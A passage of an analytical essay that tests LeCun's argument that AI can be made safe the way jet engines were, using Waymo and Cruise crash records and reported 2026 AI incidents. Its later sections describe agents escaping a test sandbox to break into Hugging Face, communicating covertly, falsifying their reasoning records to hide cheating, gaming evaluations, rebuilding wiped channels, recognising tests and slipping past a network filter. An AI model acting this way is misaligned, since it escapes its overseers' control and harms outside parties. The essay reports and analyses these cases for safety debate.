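Newer research supports the narrower claim well. PARTS, an American partnership in which carmakers pool data with the government, reported in 2025 that emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. This is the gradual improvement that premise 3 predicts. The overall effect on road safety is smaller. Waymo says that emergency braking reduces rear-end crashes by about 50% and that they make up only about a quarter of all crashes, which implies that it prevents about one crash in eight.

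The benefit also depends on lighting. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, found in 2022 that systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, but made no difference on unlit roads at night.

Braking for no reason is also dangerous, because the car behind may not stop in time. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* reports that by May 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had received 758 complaints of such "phantom braking" in two Tesla models. False alarms can outnumber real emergencies. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once in 100,000 miles and a harmless shadow once a mile. If it brakes for only one shadow in 10,000, it will brake needlessly ten times for every real emergency.

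Emergency braking is therefore good evidence that engineers can improve an AI component and save lives with it. It is weaker evidence about AI that takes over a whole task, because a human still does nearly all the driving.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's taxis drive with nobody at the wheel. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police-reported crashes of human drivers. They matched the two groups by vehicle type, road type and location.

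The largest reduction was at intersections, where crashes between vehicles that injured someone were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but Waymo's own safety researchers wrote it, and the company supplied the mileage.

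*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for IIHS, reached a broadly similar result. From the crash reports that companies must file, it counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people often report nothing, so counting every report would have made the comparison unfair to the cars. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the count as 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million, which was 68% below the human rate.

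The results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two sources count different crashes over different periods. Waymo also raises the human crash rate because it assumes that people do not report 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

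Waymo publishes data for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. The table compares some of its injury crashes with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
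| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. Other drivers probably cause most of them, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Even this smaller reduction contradicts an earlier worry, based on an IEEE Spectrum report that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions.

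Empty cars explain part of Waymo's advantage in injuries. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering all American operators, Jang (2026) found that the car had no passenger in about half of driverless crashes. In a sample of driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes among human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which they went off also fell by 82%. This is a fair answer because Jang compared the severity of crashes, not their frequency.

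Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that during the period IIHS studied, Waymo did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen.

Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. If human drivers on the same streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over 271 million miles. Equally dangerous driverless cars would have a 7% chance (e^−2.7) of having none, so even a record of no fatal crashes would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

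### The arrangements around the software

Waymo chose the conditions in which it earned this record. Analysts caution that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities gets much snow. When a car cannot interpret a scene, it can request information from a remote employee, which Waymo says has helped it expand safely. Before Waymo releases new software, its staff test it against set criteria. They also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

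Regulators add further controls. California requires one permit to run driverless cars and another to carry paying passengers, and it can suspend either. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes. It also oversees recalls, which for these cars are usually software updates.

One of Waymo's recalls followed two crashes in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. One Waymo car hit the pickup, and another hit it a few minutes later. Two human drivers would be less likely to make the same mistake, but engineers could correct every Waymo car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

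These controls depend on information from the companies. IIHS points out that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate crash rates for the other companies' cars. The favourable numbers come from Waymo alone and may not hold for its competitors.

The companies also write the descriptions of their crashes. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the reports' separate data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model's answer matched in only seven. Jang thinks its answers reflected the companies' framing of the crashes.

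When a car's automation needs a human supervisor, safety also depends on how well that person can supervise it. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising tires drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A system that rarely makes mistakes may make both problems worse. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* treats driver monitoring, the display and the moment when the driver takes over as parts of the system that a safety case must cover. It also criticises a claim that Tesla's supervised system is about seven times safer than the average driver, because that average includes many older cars without modern safety equipment.

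### The Cruise collision

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, operated in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised NHTSA, describes two of its earlier crashes in IEEE Spectrum. In one, in June 2022, a Cruise car began a left turn, predicted that an oncoming car would also turn, and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The other car was going too fast to turn and hit the Cruise car, injuring passengers in both.

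In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the length of an ordinary bus, and had rejected a correct laser reading. In both crashes the car's actions would have been sensible if its software's picture of the situation had been accurate. Cruise corrected the software after each crash.

The collision that ended Cruise's business happened on 2 October 2023. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published their reports the following January. A human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped.

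The software then classified the collision as a side impact, and its programmed response was to pull over. The car dragged the woman underneath it about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some sort of collision had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

The planning step worked as its designers intended, but it used a wrong description of the situation. The rule had a sensible purpose. Driverless cars stop when they cannot resolve their uncertainty, and Cummings notes that stopped cars have blocked streets, sometimes for hours, and kept emergency vehicles out. In one case about 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their remote centre and jammed traffic. Always stopping and always pulling over are both hazardous, so the designers needed a constraint against moving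 while someone might be under the car, and a reliable way to detect when that was the case. A defender of LeCun could fairly call the failure a fixable engineering fault.

Cruise's conduct afterwards was a separate failure. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than a hundred employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's representatives met officials the next day. The representatives planned to rely on the video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and they did not mention the dragging themselves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

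Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

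If Cruise had told officials everything, the woman would still have been hurt, but they could have acted about three weeks earlier. Cruise kept running driverless taxis during those weeks and did not recall the software in its 950 cars until November. Better software would have spared her, but Cruise would still have dealt with regulators the same way when the next fault appeared. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

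### From driving to general AI

Vendrov expected safety work on LeCun's design to resemble the work on self-driving cars. He wrote that engineers can understand and debug each component of such a car fairly easily, but that the interactions between components in widely varying surroundings require huge, continuing investment in testing and backups. He thought that whether an AI of this kind caused a catastrophe would depend mostly on the people deploying it, who decide how much power to give it, how far ahead it may plan, and how carefully to check its plans.

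Waymo and Cruise partly support his argument, since they ran similar services in the same city under the same regulators, with very different results. But their software differed as well as their management, and nobody can compare their crash rates without Cruise's mileage. The effects of software and management are hard to separate because managers decide how much testing to pay for. Vendrov cites a rule of thumb from computing that each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much, so going from 99% to 99.99% would cost a hundred times as much. When General Motors gave up, it cited the time and money that expansion would need. A company that cannot afford to make its cars more reliable might also decide to launch them anyway.

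Waymo's record is the best evidence so far for premise 3, because it shows that engineers can build a machine that perceives, predicts and plans, and make it much safer than the average human driver in the places where it operates. The evidence is harder to apply to general AI, partly because driving is a single task. People largely agree on which losses to count, and the police have recorded human crashes for decades, so driverless cars can be compared with human drivers. There is no measure like crashes per mile for an AI that both drafts contracts and runs a laboratory.

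Waymo could also expand by stages. According to IIHS, it opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, and Los Angeles in 2023, and began a limited service in Austin in 2024. LeCun similarly recommended to Ng's audience that AI be deployed on a small scale first. The operator of a general AI could allow it a few tasks and add others as evidence accumulates, but the AI would be a special-purpose machine until the list grew long.

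## Whether AI can be made safe by learning from failures

Repeated engineering made jet engines reliable, and it has made Waymo's taxis safer than the average human driver in the cities where they run. According to premise 3 of the turbojet argument, the same process will work on objective-driven AI. That depends on the kind of failures the technology produces. "Failure" here has its everyday meaning, which includes accidents in which every part met its specification. Engineers can learn from a failure if five conditions hold:

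1. Enough people and institutions survive it to try again.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Investigators can trace it to a cause that engineers know how to remove.
4. It costs something to the people who are able to remove the cause.
5. The lesson still applies to the next version.

Jet engines met these conditions fairly well. At worst, a crash killed everyone aboard but left the industry intact. An engine that stops in the air is obvious, and investigators can usually recover the broken parts. Airlines lose money on every shutdown, and airliner designs change so slowly that lessons from one model apply to the next. Learning slowed when a condition was not met, as when investigators blamed Air Force accidents on pilots, or when the early 747s introduced a new generation of engines.

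### Failures that allow no second attempt

Suppose, with invented figures, that after each failure engineers make a fix that removes a fifth of the remaining failure rate. After n fixes the rate is

λ(n) = λ(0) × 0.8^n,

so it takes 31 fixes to make failures a thousand times rarer. Suppose also that each failure has a chance q of being a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. The chance of getting through all 31 failures is (1 − q)^31. For jets q was practically zero. If q is 1%, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere along the way is 27%.

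LeCun thinks q will be close to zero for as long as it matters. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that human-level AI will not arrive in a single event. He expects engineers to start with systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot, then make them smarter while adding guardrails and learning how to write them. He said this would take a decade or more and called it "ridiculous" to think that getting it slightly wrong would kill everyone. In the calculation, if 25 of the 31 failures happen to harmless systems and only the last six carry the 1% risk, the chance of catastrophe falls from 27% to 6%. Gradual progress is therefore a real answer to the objection, though a 6% chance of permanent loss is not small.

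The turbojet argument also assumes that AI will become cat-like in everything before it becomes superhuman in anything. LeCun himself denies that intelligence is a single scale. He told Fridman that it is a collection of skills, and that orangutans are smarter than people in some ways. If so, AI need not develop in that order. In a 2023 interview with the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, he observed that AI could not clear a table and load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can do. Three years later, AI agents still could not be trusted with that chore, but they were breaking into companies' computers.

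In reply, Hinton has compared today's AI to a tiger cub. The cub is easy to handle, but its owner still has to be sure it will be safe as an adult. Its good behaviour is poor evidence of that because a cub could not do much damage if it tried. LeCun's cat-level systems would be informative about errors that cats can make, such as misjudging a distance, but much less informative about errors that require planning against a human overseer.

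LeCun doesn't expect such planning, because he thinks an intelligent creature outside a social hierarchy, such as the orangutan, has no wish to dominate. He told Fridman that developers have every incentive to make AI submissive. He proposed one guardrail requiring the system to obey humans and another forbidding it to obey when that would hurt other humans, "within limits". According to the TIME interview, he thinks Hinton fears that any entity more intelligent than humans will want to take over. Since 2023, Hinton has publicly made a somewhat different argument, that a system able to set its own intermediate goals will find that more control helps with nearly all of them, much as Russell's coffee robot finds the off switch in its way. The orangutan example addresses whether an AI would want to dominate, but not whether control would be useful for its other goals, so LeCun has to rely on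 the guardrails for that.

He also told Fridman that many developers will build AI, and that if one system goes rogue, people can use the well-behaved ones against it, like police. This requires the well-behaved systems to be trustworthy and at least as capable as the rogue one. Bengio doubts that they would be trustworthy. He told Robert Wiblin in an April 2026 interview that today's monitors are language models too and may themselves deceive.

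Bengio argues that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable, and that the uncertainty is too large for anyone to rule it out. He does not claim that disaster is likely. He and LeCun could agree on every number in the calculation above and still disagree about whether to proceed.

### Noticing a failure and finding its cause

An instructive AI failure occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tools. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* (2026). The breach prompted Anthropic to review its own tests.

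Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (2026) dates the start of the trouble much earlier, to May, when agents in training found ways to message each other and reach the internet. People discovered this more than two months later, largely by accident. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own reasoning to hide that they had cheated on their tasks, whereas a cracked turbine blade that escapes inspection has done nothing to avoid it.

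Tests before release have a similar weakness. Bengio says that the most advanced models can already tell when they are being tested and behave differently. Jet engines have also passed tests and then failed in service. In the Kegworth accident, the engine's damaging vibration appeared only at high power above 10,000 feet, and its maker could have found it by testing at that height. Realistic tests would help with AI too, but only if the model could not recognize them in some other way.

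Poor detection makes the first problem worse. If developers notice only one failure in four, 124 failures have to happen for them to make 31 fixes. If each failure has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 71%.

AI has an advantage over aviation in tracing the causes of failures. Crash investigators work from wreckage and flight recorders, whereas OpenAI's agents left messages and written reasoning. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed what had happened inside OpenAI and published their findings in August. *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (The Indian Express, 2026) summarises them. OpenAI had expected each agent to work alone, but the agents divided the work and shared discoveries. Some of their tasks were effectively impossible, and they began looking for other ways to satisfy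 the evaluation.

Even with good records, people disagree about the cause. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun told Fortune he has "zero concerns" about the incidents. He considers them "totally preventable", blames poor oversight and "horribly designed" test environments, and says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". The journalist Higgins (2026) similarly concludes in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, objects to calling an agent reckless at all, since its only purposes are those that its developers' specifications, incentives and tests produce. Bengio, by contrast, sees agents willing to cheat and deceive in pursuit of goals nobody intended, which researchers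 had been finding in controlled tests for months.

The dispute matters because a company that blames the sandbox will rebuild it, while one that blames the agents will change their training. There is some evidence for both diagnoses. According to Social Europe, the evaluators set test tasks of which 30% to 40% were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents found a way to get full marks anyway, then attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that a scorer would check how they had done it. But a minority refused to join in, calling the attack unethical and outside their task. Since agents in much the same situation behaved differently, the leaky sandbox cannot be the whole explanation.

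LeCun's diagnosis is also awkward for the turbojet argument. If the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked, they were reliable and still harmed outsiders, so making them better at doing what people ask would not have helped Hugging Face.

### Fixes that do not last

Junkers shortened its turbine blades to stop them from breaking, and the blades stayed shorter. OpenAI's first repair did not last. Between the training phase and the later tests, the company cleaned its systems and wiped the channels through which the agents had communicated. But training had already rewarded the behaviour, and the cleaning did not change that, so the agents rebuilt the channels from scratch, as Social Europe describes. Jet engines also had many incomplete repairs, but unlike an engine, a capable agent searches for a way around the repair, and more capable agents are better at this.

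Human attackers also adapt, which LeCun expects and does not find alarming. He told Fridman that the history of the world is a "cat and mouse game" in which every advance meets a countermeasure. His example is an AI built to spread propaganda, which would have to get past each person's own AI assistant, much as junk mail has to get past a spam filter. Bengio uses the same phrase for what worries him. He told Wiblin that developers are patching one unwanted behaviour after another, that this gets harder as models grow more capable, and that a smart enough AI will find a way round the patches.

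The spam filter supports LeCun's argument as long as the losses are small. Filters let some junk through every day, but people mostly tolerate this, and the makers adjust the filters. The same rate of misses would be intolerable for attacks on a power grid, so an endless contest between attackers and defenders is acceptable only when the defender can withstand some successful attacks.

Bengio's alternative is a different design called Scientist AI, a model trained to estimate whether claims are true, with no goals of its own. In January 2026 he said that this work had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He first proposed using it as an independent monitor that estimates whether another AI's action would cause harm. He has since extended it to a system that acts, using the predictor to estimate the probability that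 an action will achieve the user's goal while remaining safe.

Bengio's position is closer to LeCun's than their public quarrel suggests. Both want to abandon the way companies now train language models, and both would have a system predict the results of an action before taking it. LeCun would give the system objectives and restrain it with guardrails that people improve with experience. Bengio wants mathematical assurance beforehand that the predictor has no hidden goals, while LeCun told Fridman that there will be no mathematical proof of safety. Bengio admits that his guarantee would not stop people from misusing a safe system, which he now thinks is probably more likely than losing control of one. The guarantee also depends on training that meets the conditions of his theory, and critics doubt that it would hold as well in practice or be ready in time.

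### New versions and old lessons

Airliner designs change slowly, but AI developers replace their leading models within months. In the earlier calculation, three fixes cut the failure rate to about half, since 0.8^3 = 0.51. If a new version then doubles the rate, it returns to about its original level, and engineers can go on fixing failures indefinitely without lowering it over time.

Newer models can behave better than older ones. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, only the newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. But a lesson from an earlier failure can stop applying when a new model is more capable, even if that model handles the old problem better. Bengio is especially worried that companies will use AI they cannot trust to design its own successors. Any deception in the first model might then pass into the next, and engineers would understand each version less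 well than the one before.

LeCun's forecast poses a similar problem for his own argument. He predicts that the industry will recognise the shift away from language models by early 2027, according to the notes to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). If he is right, much of what developers have learned about correcting language models will be of little use for objective-driven AI. Their lessons about sealed test environments, monitoring and the authority to stop a test should still apply, because these don't depend on how the model works inside.

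### Harm to people who are not customers

Unreliable engines hurt the airline that buys them and its passengers, who can choose another airline. AI failures can also hurt people who never chose the system. The test that broke into Hugging Face harmed a company that had bought nothing from the testers. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, describes similar incidents from 2026. An Australian lost a place on a gym's waiting list to someone else's AI assistant, whose owner presumably had no complaint, and a government in the Asia-Pacific region lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents.

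When the people harmed are not customers, the market gives the developer little reason to act. Doctors warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, but it worked well in engines and motorists were content. The lead harmed everyone who breathed the exhaust, children most of all, and the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars did so in 2021. Engineers knew the cause and had alternatives, so the delay came mostly from the fourth condition.

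Governments can use liability to make companies bear the cost of failures they would otherwise escape. Dignum wants companies to be liable for foreseeable harm, and she objects when they present incidents as an unavoidable part of progress, because that makes a business decision look inevitable. Liability works less well for open-source models, which LeCun has long championed as a protection against a few companies controlling AI. In 2023 he made the fair point that such models had been available for years without massive misuse. But once people have copied a model, its developer cannot recall every copy, whereas Waymo can correct all its cars at once. A victim may also have trouble finding anybody to sue.

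### The choice of the jet engine as the comparison

LeCun often cites past alarms that turned out to be foolish. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he mentioned fears that electricity would kill everyone, that train passengers couldn't breathe above 50 kilometres an hour, and that comic books and jazz would ruin the young. Critics answer that this is survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the cases that made it through some selection process. People remember the alarms about trains as foolish because trains turned out to be acceptable. Such lists leave out the warnings about leaded petrol, asbestos and passenger airships because those warnings were right.

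Suppose people had raised alarms about 100 new technologies and 40 of the alarms had been justified. A list of examples drawn only from the other 60 would contain only false alarms, no matter how long it was. Counting AI among the 60 would require already knowing that it is safe, which is the point in dispute.

The critique weakens the argument from old alarms more than the argument from turbojets. LeCun says that jets turned out well through testing and redesign, and one can ask whether that process is available for AI. Still, the choice of example affects the answer. Airships also had decades of redesign and paying passengers, but their builders never made them safe enough to compete with aeroplanes. A biased sample leaves the forecast without support from history until someone compares the conditions that separated the successes from the failures, but it doesn't show that AI will be dangerous.

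### The pauses of 2026

LeCun's forecast requires developers to stop when they find a dangerous fault, and several did so in 2026. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted its external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

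This is the kind of learning LeCun predicted, but it was expensive for the companies and incomplete. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September, after the first round of changes, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused most other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and announced a system for publishing such cases. OpenAI warned that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer", according to The Indian Express.

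A supporter of premise 3 can read the sequence as several rounds of correction in one summer, with little physical harm to anyone. Bengio reads it as a reason to prevent such cases instead of dealing with them afterwards. Both readings are reasonable, because the incidents were survivable, but outsiders bore some of the harm and the companies themselves chose when to stop and resume.

These were language models, which LeCun exempts from his argument, so neither the failures nor the pauses are evidence about his design. The pauses are mixed evidence about how companies behave under pressure, which will matter for whoever deploys objective-driven AI. LeCun objected to slowing down long before these incidents. He told JoongAng Ilbo in 2023 that delaying research only makes things worse, because research is how people learn to make AI safer.

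### Incident reporting in aviation and AI

Engineers outside a company can learn from its failures only if they hear about them. Aviation has long had rules for reporting failures, and some now exist for AI.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FAA rule on long flights with two engines | Every unplanned engine shutdown | 96 hours |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
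| EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |

Airlines must report engine shutdowns even when nobody is hurt, which is most of the time, so the FAA gets hundreds of warnings for each disaster. The AI laws mostly require reports only of serious harm. California's also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is arguable whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified, since nobody was injured and it began in a test. An airline would clearly have had to report an in-flight engine failure that serious.

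AI incident reports are also shared less widely than in aviation, where even rival engine makers share their failure records. California keeps its reports confidential and will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027, so a competitor with the same fault in its test environment could not learn about it from the state in time. The laboratories learned about each other's break-ins in July because OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily published accounts. Driverless cars are an exception because companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, though the Cruise case showed that a company can leave out crucial details.

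Some people inside the industry think reporting comes too late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. A nuclear plant's owner has to satisfy a regulator about hazards before starting the reactor, and American plants must also report certain faults within hours even if no radiation escapes. Laboratories are already training and testing language models, so a regulator would have designs to assess, though LeCun could object that it cannot assess human-level objective-driven AI, which nobody has designed yet.
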